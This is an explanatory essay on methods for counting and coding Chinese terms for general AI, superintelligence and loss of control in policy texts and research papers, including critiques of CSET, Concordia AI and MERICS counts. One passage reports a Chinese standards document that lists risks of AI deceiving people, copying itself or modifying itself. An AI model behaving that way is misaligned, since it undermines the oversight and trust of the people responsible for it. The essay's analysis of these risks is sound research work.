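# Measuring how often and how consistently Chinese texts use terms for general AI, superintelligence and loss of control

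## The Chinese terms, the texts and the organisations that track them

Analysts of Chinese AI policy often search government papers, technical standards, speeches and research articles for terms that mean AI with broad, general ability, AI far beyond human ability, or AI that people can no longer control. Many treat a change in how often these terms appear as a sign of how seriously people in China take the risk of an AI catastrophe. The method is appealing because the texts are public and the leadership's private discussions are not, but it is easy to get wrong.

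If 失控 (shikong, "loss of control") appears more often in this year's Chinese government documents than in last year's, Beijing could be more worried. But the government could also have issued more documents or longer ones, or writers could have used the word for a runaway market or a failing power grid. Officials could also have copied it from a leader's speech, as they do with any approved wording, or 提法 (tifa, "set phrase"). Readers of *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, had to judge how much such a mention meant in September 2026, when an issue's headline reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

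### General AI, superintelligence and loss of control

The usual Chinese term for general AI is 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng). 通用 means "in general use" or "universal", 人工 means "artificial" and 智能 means "intelligence", so the literal translation is "general artificial intelligence". The English term is "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained the difference in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*. They said that Ben Goertzel, an AGI proponent who spent years in China, popularised the English term in the early 2000s, while his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later acknowledged that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue the acronym "GAI".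 CSET has since adopted "GAI". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "general artificial intelligence (GAI)".

The importance of the word order is less clear. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) emphasised it in *China's Advanced AI Research*. In the Chinese term, "general" describes the artificial intelligence, whereas the English term contains "general intelligence", a phrase psychologists coined for human beings. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that 通用人工智能 refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, match it, or exceed it in some or all domains. In the interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang gave the difference less weight. By then they had studied thousands of documents and found that the Chinese and English terms were used interchangeably, often with "AGI"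 in parentheses after the Chinese.

The two statements are partly compatible, since a writer can use the terms interchangeably without having human-level AI in mind. But if the terms are interchangeable, every occurrence of 通用人工智能 should be counted as a mention of AGI, whereas if the 2022 reading is right, some occurrences refer only to software that handles many tasks instead of one.

Some writers, particularly in older texts, use 强人工智能 (qiang rengong zhineng, "strong artificial intelligence") instead of 通用人工智能. In May 2021, the computer scientist Gao Wen's views on routes to strong AI, and on safety measures for them, appeared under a title that a search for 通用人工智能 would miss. Writers also differ in what they mean by "strong". Hannas and colleagues translate 强人工智能 as AGI in 2018 writing by military academics. But they also cite a 2021 work on AI in weapons by Yang Zuomin, which sets out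 four stages: weak AI, strong AI, general AI and superintelligence. For Yang, strong AI rests on algorithms and perception, and general AI rests on cognition.

The wording also varies in smaller ways. Alibaba's research academy announced in 2021 that it wanted to build the world's leading 通用性的人工智能, which adds two characters to the standard term, so an exact search for that term misses it. Some writers use the English abbreviation instead of the Chinese term. The army newspaper *PLA Daily* headlined a January 2025 essay AGI带来的战争思考 (*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*).

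One common word for AI far beyond human ability is 超级智能 (chaoji zhineng), literally "super intelligence". Alternatives include 超智能 (chao zhineng), which CSET put in its 2022 keyword list, and 超人工智能 (chao rengong zhineng), which the military academics of 2018 used. Businesspeople may prefer the English letters ASI, for artificial superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in Chinese that AGI is a certainty and that ASI is the ultimate goal.

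失控 combines 失, "lose", and 控, "control". Chinese speakers use it of cars, fires and tempers as readily as of machines, so only some of its uses refer to AI escaping human control. Writers can be more explicit with a paraphrase such as 脱离人类控制 (tuoli renlei kongzhi, "slipping from human control"). AI researchers also use 控制问题 (kongzhi wenti), a direct translation of "control problem", the English name for the difficulty of keeping a very capable AI under human direction. CSET's 2022 keyword list has more than a hundred entries, including 控制问题 but not 失控. Hannas and colleagues called the list a first attempt and drew it up to find research on advanced AI, so the omission is hardly a fault. But an analyst who used the list to study official anxiety would miss every passage where 失控 is the only relevant term.

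Searching for "AI safety" instead would give ambiguous results. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains near the start that the Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 (rengong zhineng anquan) covers both AI "safety", meaning protection against accidents and misuse, and AI "security", meaning protection of the AI system itself against attack. A rise in the phrase's use may therefore reflect worry about hackers and stolen data.

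### What each kind of text commits the state to

A sentence adds the same amount to a count whether it appears in a Party resolution or a conference paper, but its consequences differ greatly. Kwan Yee Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on behalf of Concordia AI, arranged the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Ng put the resolutions of Party plenums, the full meetings of the Central Committee, among the most authoritative indications of what the leadership thinks. The table extends that ordering to the other texts that analysts search.

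| Kind of text | Example | What it can commit the state to |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party documents | Resolution of the Third Plenum, July 2024 | The overall direction of policy, which the administration then has to turn into measures |
| State Council plans | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Goals, and tasks for ministries and local governments |
| Rules from ministries and regulators | The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on generative AI | Legal duties for companies, which officials can enforce |
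| Standards-body documents | Technical documents from TC260, an official standards committee | Recommended practice, voluntary unless a binding rule draws on it |
| State think-tank reports | Reports by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Nothing; officials may take the advice or leave it |
| Academic papers | Articles in Chinese computer science journals | Nothing; the authors speak for themselves |
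| Press | *PLA Daily* | Nothing directly, though Party and army papers relay approved wording |

Local governments are hard to place in this ranking because their policies bind only their own area, but China has long tried out policies locally before adopting them nationally. Ng reported that by late 2024 Concordia AI had identified six provincial jurisdictions with policies on AGI or large models, and these policies aimed mainly to promote development.

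The boundary between binding and voluntary texts is also less clear than a table suggests. Chinese rules require developers of generative AI services to assess the safety of their own products. In practice, according to Ng, these assessments largely followed a technical document from February 2024, in which TC260 advised companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or modifies itself. TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard, which would carry more authority, but the first draft, in May, did not specify these risks. An analyst who pooled the two texts would count the mentions and miss that the draft standard had left them out. The committee soon discussed such risks at length in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

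A longer text can also carry less authority than a shorter one, even though it has more room for alarming vocabulary. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers two texts. The first is a finalised regulation on AI companions that prohibits virtual partner services for minors. The second is a 90-page report from a major standard-setting body, which maps 11 threats from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and proposes eight new standards but does not prohibit anything.

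The most authoritative signals may contain none of the search terms. At the Third Plenum, the Party proposed to set up oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The official study materials, which Xi Jinping co-edited, class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside biological security and natural disasters. Ng considered this one of the strongest public signs that China's top leadership was concerned. A search for the terms for general AI, superintelligence or loss of control could still miss the proposal, because as Ng reported it, it does not need those words.

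### Who counts, and what they count

Three organisations supply much of what English-language readers know about these texts, and they do different work.

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It publishes regular briefs on Chinese policy and research, a recurring report on the state of AI safety in China (the latest edition came out in July 2026) and the results of its own tests of AI models. Its best-known figures are counts of papers. In the 2024 report, its staff found an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI over six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. They selected papers by subject rather than by particular words. They read policy documents closely, then summarise and interpret them. Because they work on AI safety, they will notice remarks about loss of control that others would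 skip, so their briefs are useful for finding such remarks but unreliable for judging how common they are.

CSET, which Georgetown University established in January 2019, analyses security and emerging technology for policymakers and has an in-house team that translates Chinese documents. Its researchers use search terms to find candidate papers. For *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), they searched large databases of scholarly literature for Chinese and English terms, including 通用人工智能. They discarded thousands of off-topic papers and kept 850 on subjects that they judged to be precursors of general AI. This figure therefore counts papers that experts chose, and CSET conceded that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert opinion behind the choice.

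DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), specialists discussed what stood out to them about technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the years to 2030. Paul Triolo wrote that the plan calls for exploring artificial general intelligence, while Johanna Costigan read the same Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI. Close reading brings out such disagreements, which a term count would hide. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the previous plan, of 2021. His figures show how central AI has become to Chinese planning, but they do not separate general AI from AI in factories and hospitals.

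None of the three organisations says it regularly counts how often 通用人工智能, 超级智能 or 失控 appear in Chinese policy texts. Analysts' claims that such language is spreading usually rest on a specialist's reading of many documents over time. Such specialists are good judges of what a passage means, but their memory is a less reliable guide to whether a word has become more common, especially when the number of documents is also growing.

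### Frequency, consistency and concern

People who search these texts often want to measure frequency, which is how often a term occurs, or consistency, which is how far texts use the same word for a concept and give that word the same meaning. Usage is not always consistent. Yang uses "strong AI" for a stage below general AI, while others use it for general AI itself. CSET translated 通用人工智能 as "general AI" in 2022 and as "General Purpose AI" in 2023. Anyone with the documents and enough patience can check claims about frequency and consistency.

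Concern is a belief that AI could cause mass harm or escape human control, together with the priority someone gives to preventing it. An analyst has to infer the concern of people and institutions from what they write and do, and the inference can be wrong even when a passage is clearly about these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a long safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

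Some writers use these terms without alarm. Song Bing, a vice president of the Berggruen Institute who runs its China centre at Peking University, edited a book in which Chinese philosophers and scientists discuss AI. In an interview that Hannas and colleagues cite, Song used another variant, 超级机器智能 (chaoji jiqi zhineng, "machine superintelligence"), and asked what was wrong with coexisting with it.

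## How a term count in Chinese is made and checked

A search for 超级智能 would miss Song's remark about coexisting with machine superintelligence, because 超级机器智能 has two extra characters in the middle. An analyst who adds this variant will find the remark, but the hit will look the same as one from a writer who fears superintelligence. Most of the work in a term count goes into avoiding missed and misread passages, and it begins before the first search.

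### Fixing the corpus

The analyst first decides which issuing bodies, kinds of document and dates the corpus covers. The definition should be precise enough for someone else to assemble the same texts. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of 40 official documents from 2017 to 2026, nearly meets this standard because it lists each document by title and date. Because its compilers picked documents on AI governance, an analyst can use it to study how the wording of AI policy changes, but not how much of the government's output deals with AI.

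*CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of 337,038 laws, regulations and ministerial rules that China's central authorities issued between October 1949 and March 2023. More than 95% are ministerial rules, so a raw count across the whole collection mostly measures how ministries write. The collection leaves out leaders' speeches and ends a few months before China issued its rules on generative AI. Sun and colleagues also caution that the authorities withhold many documents from politically sensitive periods, so the corpus shows only the policy that China has made public.

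Extending a corpus can create a false trend. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) describes several versions of this collection. One runs to 2024, and another adds provincial, prefectural and county documents, bringing the total to about five million. If an analyst took the earlier years from one version and the later years from another, the vocabulary would change simply because county governments and ministries write about different things.

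A fixed panel of sources avoids this problem. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for signs of AI-written text rather than particular terms, but their design would suit a term count. They took up to 100 documents a year from each of ten American and Chinese sources, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and *PLA Daily*, and they recommend that anyone monitoring such sources set the selection rules in advance. Their collection ended on 25 April 2026, so it has only 19 State Council documents for that year, compared with 48 for 2025. Raw counts for those two years would therefore show a fall caused by the shorter collection period in 2026.

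By 2026, their detector flagged an average of 13% of the text in each Cyberspace Administration document as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and there is little independent evidence on how well this one works in Chinese. But if officials are drafting with language models, some changes in how often official texts use a term may come from the software.

Next, the analyst removes duplicates. Chinese agencies repost each other's documents and newspapers reprint them, so one sentence can appear on a dozen websites. Comparing titles catches many reposts, and Chang and colleagues cleaned their largest collection this way. The analyst should also remove any English translation in the same file, as well as contents pages, since a chapter title containing 失控 would otherwise count twice.

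Local reissues are harder to count because local governments often adapt a central directive without citing its document number. If ten provinces copy one sentence about loss of control, that makes ten official acts but only one piece of original drafting. Researchers should count all ten when measuring how far a phrase has spread, but group them together when measuring how many officials thought of the risk independently.

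### Choosing the search terms

People are bad at thinking of search terms. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) tested 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a highly selective American college. The researchers described 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" and asked for keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law. The median participant listed eight words. The participants listed 149 different words in total, but 66% of those words appeared on only one list, and no two lists were the same. When the researchers repeated the exercise with posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, 59% of the words appeared on only one list.

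The participants would have recognised most of the words they left out, but they could not recall them. King and colleagues gathered the posts that each of the 43 Boston lists would retrieve and scored their tone. Depending on which words the list included, a researcher could have concluded that the public mood was extremely negative, slightly negative or fairly positive.

Their remedy has a computer do the recalling, while a person still judges the results. The user supplies a reference set of documents that are certainly about the concept, and a larger search set that probably contains more such documents along with many unrelated ones. The computer then trains several classifiers (programs that learn to sort documents) to tell the two sets apart. Sometimes a classifier wrongly assigns a search-set document to the reference set. These mistakes are useful because such a document resembles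 the reference documents and may well be about the same concept.

The algorithm collects these misplaced documents into a target set and looks for words that appear in a larger share of documents there than in the rest of the search set. For example, a word in 5 of 10 target documents and 15 of 50 others counts as a target word, since 50% is more than 30%. The algorithm ranks the words by how well they separate the two groups, and the user picks the good ones and can run the algorithm again. In a test on the Boston posts, the algorithm's top 145 words, chosen without human help, found relevant posts about as well as the 145 words from all 43 participants combined and brought in fewer irrelevant ones.

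The Chinese examples come from the 2012 scandal around Bo Xilai, then Party chief of Chongqing. Many social media sites blocked posts that named him or others involved, so users invented substitutes. King and colleagues used posts containing "bxl", Bo's initials, as the reference set and posts about the "Chongqing incident" as the search set. The top 100 words included a homophone for the name of Wang Lijun, the city's former police chief. They then used posts containing the homophone as the reference set and found another nickname for Wang, "matron". They also found "bu xing le", which means "not OK" and has the same initials as Bo Xilai.

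Officials' wording about AI also changes, though not to evade censors. An analyst could look for paraphrases of 失控, such as 脱离人类控制, by using paragraphs in which 失控 clearly refers to AI as the reference set and other paragraphs about AI as the search set. Passages with such paraphrases are probably rare, which would make the search harder. When King and colleagues cut the relevant documents to 1% of the search set, the quality of the suggested words fell sharply after the first few.

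The analyst should search for the same final list of terms in every period, whatever the method. Adding a newly fashionable term only to the latest year would inflate that year's count relative to earlier years.

### Searching text without spaces

Chinese text has no spaces between words, and most words are two or more characters long, so a computer cannot easily detect where one word ends and the next begins. The simplest search ignores word boundaries and finds every exact match for a string of characters, but some matches join the end of one word to the start of the next.

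A string search for 强人工智能 ("strong artificial intelligence") is especially prone to false matches. Chinese policy documents often call on officials to 加强人工智能治理 (jiaqiang rengong zhineng zhili, "strengthen AI governance"). The search would count this routine instruction as a mention of strong AI, because the second character of the verb 加强 is followed by 人工智能. A search for 失控 ("loss of control") would also match 水土流失控制 (shuitu liushi kongzhi, "soil erosion control"), where 失 ends one word and 控 begins the next. A search for 超级智能 ("superintelligence") would match the first four characters of 超级智能体 (chaoji zhineng ti, "super agent"), which can describe an ordinary AI product.

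Segmentation software is designed to avoid these errors by dividing the text into words first. The free program jieba, for example, finds the most probable way to split a sentence into words, using a dictionary that records how common each word is. For text the dictionary does not cover, jieba estimates whether each character begins, continues or ends a word. It should split the governance phrase into 加强, 人工智能 and 治理, which would remove the false mention of strong AI.

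But segmentation creates its own errors. If the dictionary has no entry for 通用人工智能, the program may split the term into 通用 and 人工智能, and a search for the whole term will miss it. The analyst can add entries, but only for terms they already know. Different programs also split the same sentence differently, which is a good reason to measure the length of Chinese texts in characters rather than words.

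Dividing the text by hand is more reliable, but only practical for small corpora. In *A Corpus of Adpositional Supersenses for Mandarin Chinese* (2020), annotators did this for a Mandarin version of *The Little Prince*. Nobody could do it for the 3.3 million paragraphs in *CAPC-CG*.

For rare terms, searching for the string and reading the matches is usually better than segmenting the text into words first, because a reader can discard false matches but never sees the passages that segmentation lost. The text still needs some preparation, since a line break in a PDF can separate 失 from 控, and some documents print "AGI" in full-width letters, which a computer treats as different characters. The analyst also has to decide how to count terms that contain other terms, since every 通用人工智能 also matches 人工智能.

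### Reading the hits and checking the reading

A coder then reads each hit in context and assigns it to a category by meaning. Coders need written rules, usually in a codebook, because many cases are borderline. For example, a warning that a self-driving car could go 失控 (out of control) might count as AI escaping human control or as a traffic accident. In a warning about AI-generated rumours spreading out of control, the rumours have escaped control, not the AI. Sun and colleagues instruct coders in their codebook never to rely on keywords alone, even for words as plain as "must" and "forbid".

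A second person should code the same hits without seeing the first person's answers. The obvious check is the percentage of hits on which they agree, but this can be misleading when one category is much larger than the others. Two coders who each marked 95% of hits as irrelevant, entirely at random, would still agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

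Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In a study by Chang and colleagues, two experts read 119 pairs of Chinese policy paragraphs and judged whether both paragraphs in each pair governed the same policy domain. They agreed on 88.2% of the pairs. One said yes to 36 pairs and the other to 40, so by chance they would both have said yes to about 10% of the pairs and no to about 46%. That makes pₑ roughly 0.56 and kappa about 0.73. The experts also judged whether the later paragraph continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or was unrelated to it. On this harder question they agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.527.

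Training helps coders agree. Sun and colleagues had three coders classify paragraphs by the kind of instruction each paragraph gave to officials. Over three rounds of coding, discussion and rule changes, the coders' agreement rose from 0.670 to 0.864, measured by a version of kappa for several coders.

But coders can agree with each other and still apply the wrong definition. In the work by Chang and colleagues, the original labels followed a lenient instruction to call two paragraphs unrelated only if their subjects were clearly different. The two experts later used a stricter codebook and agreed closely with each other, but each matched the original yes-or-no labels on fewer than half of the pairs. A count of 失控 could shift just as much if the codebook changed between years, so the analyst should publish the codebook with the results and recode earlier hits whenever the rules change.

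### Language models as coders

Two people can read 20 hits in an afternoon, but 20,000 would take far longer, so researchers have tried using language models to do the coding. In *CAPC-CG*, the models classified paragraphs by whether they told officials to act, prohibited something or did neither. With written instructions alone, GPT-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.618 against the experts' labels. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on paragraphs that experts had labelled, its kappa rose to 0.841.

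The policy-change task was harder. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 all scored below 0.30 when Chang and colleagues gave them instructions alone. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, reached 0.524 after fine-tuning on expert labels, almost exactly matching the agreement between the two human experts. Stronger models released since then may need less fine-tuning. Neither team asked a model whether 失控 referred to AI escaping human control, so an analyst who wants to use one for this should first test it on a few hundred hand-coded hits.

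A language model will not make up for a vague definition. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and people and models tended to disagree over the same ambiguous texts. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among the students and among the more capable models.

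### From hits to a comparison

Longer texts usually contain more hits, so the analyst divides by length. With c hits in n characters:

rate per 10,000 characters = 10,000 × c ÷ n

Another option is to ask how many documents use the term at all:

document share = documents with at least one hit ÷ all documents in the corpus

The two measures can diverge. One long report that repeats a term 50 times will raise the rate but hardly change the document share. The reverse happens when many documents each mention the term once in passing.

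To compare two periods, the analyst takes the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, RR, and calculates a 95% interval around it:

RR = (c₂ ÷ n₂) ÷ (c₁ ÷ n₁)

95% interval = exp(ln RR ± 1.96 √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂))

The calculation uses logarithms so that a doubling and a halving are equally far from no change. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the log of the ratio would vary by chance. The standard error depends only on the number of hits in each period. The formula fails if either period has no hits.

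In an invented example, an analyst finds 6 hits for 失控 in 30,000 characters of documents from one year and 14 hits in 40,000 characters from the next. After reading the hits, the analyst decides that 5 from the first year and 7 from the second concern AI escaping human control.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 30,000 | 40,000 | |
| All hits for 失控 | 6 | 14 | |
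| Rate per 10,000 characters | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 (0.67 to 4.55) |
| Hits about AI escaping human control | 5 | 7 | |
| Rate of those hits | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.05 (0.33 to 3.31) |

The raw count more than doubles, but adjusting for length reduces the increase to 75%. The interval around that figure is wide, and the data fit a fall of a third about as well as a rise to more than four times the old rate. With three times as much text and the same rates, the analyst would have 18 and 42 hits and an interval of 1.01 to 3.04, which only just excludes no change.

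Reading the hits makes a bigger difference. Once the analyst keeps only those about AI escaping human control, the rise almost disappears, because most of the extra hits in the second year were about something else. Precision captures this:

precision = relevant hits ÷ all hits

Precision fell from 0.83 in the first year to 0.50 in the second. An analyst who measured it once and assumed it stayed the same would have reported a rise in the term's use that did not happen.

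Precision cannot reveal what the search missed. For that, the analyst needs recall:

recall = relevant passages found ÷ all relevant passages

Suppose the second year's documents also contain three passages that use 脱离人类控制 without 失控. The search then found 7 of the 10 relevant passages, so its recall is 0.7. Measuring recall takes more work than measuring precision because someone has to read the text that produced no hits, or at least a random sample of it. The work is worthwhile because a shift from one phrase to another can look like a loss of interest in the subject.

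The intervals in the table, though wide, are still too narrow, because the formula assumes that hits are independent and in practice they cluster. A writer who devotes a section to loss of control will use 失控 several times, and when officials repeat a set phrase, hits in different documents are also related. If every document that used the word used it twice, the 6 and 14 hits would come from only 3 and 7 documents. Using 3 and 7 in the formula's square root widens the interval to between 0.45 and 6.77.

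A better method is the cluster bootstrap, which treats the document as the unit. The computer draws documents at random from each period, putting each one back so that it can be drawn again, until it has as many as the original corpus. It calculates the ratio, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Atkinson and O'Bryan used a version of this method for their estimates. It needs a reasonable number of documents, so it is little help for comparing two editions of a single policy paper. In that case the counts are exact, but what they imply about anything beyond those two texts is uncertain.

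### A published count from MERICS

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, has published such counts for a general audience. Its 2025 web page on Chinese AI policy, *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 9% of all Chinese Party and state documents in 2024 mentioned 人工智能, and that the share had risen consistently since 2015. Because the figure is a share, growth in the total number of documents cannot by itself explain the rise.

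The text accompanying the figure omits the name of the database, the number of documents it held and whether they included local governments' documents. Without those details, nobody can repeat the count or check whether the mix of documents changed. The measure also gives the national AI plan the same weight as a farming notice with one line on AI.

By April 2026 the page had a chart of terms in AI policy documents. MERICS concluded from it that Chinese policymakers focus on using AI in particular sectors and in the "real economy", and that they are also concerned with regulation, because the documents mention security or safety and supervision. Again, the accompanying text does not list the documents, the years or how often each term occurs. The conclusion about industry is plausible and fits much other evidence. The conclusion about regulation is less well supported, because the Chinese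 word for safety also means security. Neither count separates general AI, superintelligence or loss of control from the rest of AI.

### Measuring consistency

Usage can be inconsistent because one concept has several terms or because one term covers several concepts. DigiChina's *Lexicon* gives an example of the first. Chinese writers call AI agents both 智能体 (zhineng ti, "intelligent entity") and 智能代理 (zhineng daili, "intelligent agent"), and a 2024 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used both. DigiChina took this as a sign that the definition was still developing.

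One way to put a number on this is normalised entropy. The analyst collects all the passages about a concept and works out what share, p, each of the k possible words has:

normalised entropy = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln k

Normalized entropy is 0 if everyone uses the same word and 1 if the words are equally common, so a higher figure means less consistency. If 超级智能 accounts for 70% of references to superintelligence, 超智能 for 20% and 超人工智能 for 10%, the figure is about 0.73. That is high for a case where one word clearly dominates, so it makes sense to publish the shares as well. The analyst also has to keep the list of words fixed, because adding a fourth word that nobody uses would lower the figure to 0.58.

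The same formula works for the meanings of a single word. In the invented example, the hits for 失控 split 5 to 1 between AI escaping human control and everything else in the first year, and 7 to 7 in the second. The entropy rises from 0.65 to 1, so the word has become a less reliable sign of the idea.

Changes in how consistently writers use a term can also distort its count. If 超级智能 grew from 50% of all references to superintelligence to 70%, a search for that term alone would show a 40% increase even if people discussed superintelligence as much as before.

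## Counting research papers: CSET on general AI, Concordia AI on safety

A research paper can be about general AI or its dangers without using the usual terms. An engineer designing brain-like chips may never write 通用人工智能 ("general AI"), and a team testing whether a chatbot seeks power may never write 失控 ("loss of control"). CSET and Concordia AI therefore counted papers on chosen subjects instead of counting words. Both counts are systematic, since each organisation collected papers under rules it published, but the results depend heavily on who decided what each paper was about.

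### CSET's search for general AI

CSET began with institutions in 2022, when Hannas and colleagues described about 30 Chinese organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces, three fields that they thought could lead to general AI. They picked the organisations by professional standing, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent on Chinese websites that they considered reliable. They hoped the list would form the basis of a "watchboard", a monitoring system to warn the United States of Chinese advances.

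In 2017, a national laboratory led by the search company Baidu announced that it would build a research platform for general AI, but such announcements are poor evidence of what the staff did next. In its 2023 follow-up, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET looked for the research itself in papers from 2018 to 2022.

The team first listed abilities that AI lacked and specialists thought general AI would need. They sorted these "bottlenecks" into twelve categories, including memory, self-awareness, artificial emotion, common-sense reasoning, learning from a few examples, robotics and brain-like chips. Large language models came under a category for generative AI, but CSET did not focus on them.

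The team drew up search terms in Chinese and English for each category and checked that the translations were authentic. They ran the terms through CSET's merged database of scholarly literature, which combined Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, arXiv, Papers With Code and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese journal collection. They also searched CNKI directly, along with other Chinese journal records and the open internet. Some queries paired 通用人工智能 or 类脑人工智能 (leinao rengong zhineng, "brain-inspired AI") with the names of the main Chinese journal databases.

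| Step | What CSET did | Papers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Ran the Chinese and English terms and selected from the results | About 500 |
| First filter | Removed pure neuroscience, studies that only used AI to analyse brain data, and many papers on brain-computer interfaces | About 376 (calculated from the next step) |
| Author search | Added some 130 papers by searching for the authors of the most interesting third | 506 |
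| Wider search | Followed leading scientists, related papers, funding codes, institute websites and English-language conferences, then pruned the results | 850 |

To pick the most interesting third, CSET gave a paper two points if its subject expert considered the paper significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. A paper needed three points, so it could qualify without the expert's approval. CSET used the scores only to decide whose names to search next, and kept lower-scoring papers in the collection.

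The keyword search found at most 44% of the papers that CSET kept (376 of 850). CSET warned in a note that initial search terms typically miss relevant work, and that a second search based on details such as authors and laboratories can double the number of documents. The team also went through every issue of one journal, *Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能), to check its other searches. This is a sensible way to look for missed papers, but one journal isn't enough to estimate how many the searches missed elsewhere.

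CSET discarded thousands of off-topic papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and teaching, where it considered the technology not advanced enough. If it discarded at least 2,000, then at most about 30% of the search results were on topic. Experts had to sort the results, although Hannas and colleagues had conceded in 2022 that no clear line separates ordinary AI from AI that meets someone's threshold for "advanced".

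CSET had the most trouble with English-language papers, because many journals print only an author's surname and initials in the Latin alphabet. The name 朱松纯, which is unambiguous in Chinese characters, becomes "Zhu, S.", which could refer to many people. One member of the team had written a book on this problem, but the team still could not match 30% of the first authors in English-language publications to their Chinese names.

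### What 850 papers can prove

CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward general AI are genuine, because Chinese scientists have published on all the abilities that specialists consider necessary for it. This research is in line with the ambitions of the State Council's 2017 AI plan.

Researchers in any country with a large AI sector work on computer vision, pattern recognition and reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards). CSET did not present a matching search for another country, such as Germany or South Korea, so readers cannot tell whether papers in all twelve categories show unusual ambition. A scientist who teaches a program to recognise objects from a few examples may want to build general AI or to improve a factory camera. CSET counted machine-learning papers on cognitive abilities as in scope even when the work did not imitate the brain. The team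 defended this by quoting Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice.

The most direct evidence in the collection is a group of 61 papers, about 7% of the total, that discuss AGI itself without tackling a particular bottleneck. Other papers may mention AGI in passing, but the study does not report how many use 通用人工智能 or "AGI", so it cannot show whether the term was becoming more common.

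CSET is more convincing against the narrower doubt that Chinese talk of general AI was only slogans. It found hundreds of credible papers on the harder abilities, by more than 2,000 authors, and judged that many explored their subjects in some depth. The papers show that China has people who can do this work. Other evidence, such as the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020, is more useful for judging whether those people are trying to build general AI.

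Some of the supporting figures are weaker than they look. In 2022, CSET identified 20 organisations as focused on general AI, based on their public statements. In 2023, it found papers from 17 of them, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET took this as confirmation that it had chosen well. But it had built part of the collection by searching for leading scientists from its earlier research and by looking at the websites of AI institutes, so organisations it already knew about were bound to be well represented.

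CSET also reported that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 papers, or 70% of the collection. That number is the sum of their separate totals: 153 for Peking University, 152 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, 139 for Tsinghua University, 104 for the Academy's own university and 39 for BIGAI. A paper with authors from two of these institutions would therefore count twice. There are probably many such papers, because CSET described BIGAI's work as tightly integrated with that of Peking and Tsinghua. The true share is likely to be below 70%, although Beijing would still be the main centre.

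The conclusion that foreign partners support Chinese research without driving it is also uncertain. Going by CSET's country totals, at most 122 of the 850 papers, or 14%, listed an affiliation outside mainland China. But CSET drew those totals from CNKI, which specialises in Chinese journals, and international teams usually publish in English.

CSET's claim of a "broad talent base" rests on the number of authors. The team recorded 1,760 Chinese authors, of whom 245 had two or more papers in the collection and 32 had five or more. About 86% appeared only once. This could mean that interest in general AI is widespread, or that a small core of specialists collaborates with many people who work on the subject only briefly.

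The 2023 study cannot show growth either, because its sample is not comparable with that of an earlier CSET study, from 2020. The 2020 study examined 352 papers with an average publication date of 2016, and the 2023 study examined 850 with an average date of 2021. A computer assembled the first sample, while people assembled the second using different categories. CSET's 2025 study of Chinese critiques of large language models instead examined whether such models alone can lead to general AI.

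### Concordia AI's database of safety papers

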